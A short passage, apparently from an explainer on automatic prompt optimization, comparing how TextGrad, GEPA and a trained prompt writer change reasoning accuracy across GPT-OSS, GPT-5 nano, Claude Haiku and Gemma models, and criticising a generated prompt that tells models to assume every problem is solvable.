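| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% |
| GEPA | 65.5% |

TextGrad and GEPA are programs that repeatedly revise a prompt and keep the version that scores best on a separate set of questions. GEPA's 17-point gain shows that wording can still matter a great deal for deduction, at least when a model has been told to reason only briefly. The simplest alternative would be to keep the plain instructions and raise GPT-OSS 20B's effort setting, but the table doesn't include a score for that.

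The JustLogic results concern a change of task with the same answering model. Singhal and colleagues tested a change of model only on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles. The trained writer's prompts raised accuracy by 16.8 points on GPT-OSS 20B and by 12.3 on the larger GPT-OSS 120B. Outside the GPT-OSS family, accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on GPT-5 nano, but fell by 1.7 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.7 on GPT-5.4 nano and 3.4 on Gemma 4 26B.

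Even this was an easier test than reusing an old prompt, because the writer saw each new model's responses and wrote new prompts for it. One prompt it wrote during training for the mixed reasoning problems forbids words such as "probably" and includes the line "Assume every problem is solvable." That instruction would encourage a model to invent a proof on Question B, where the correct answer is Uncertain.
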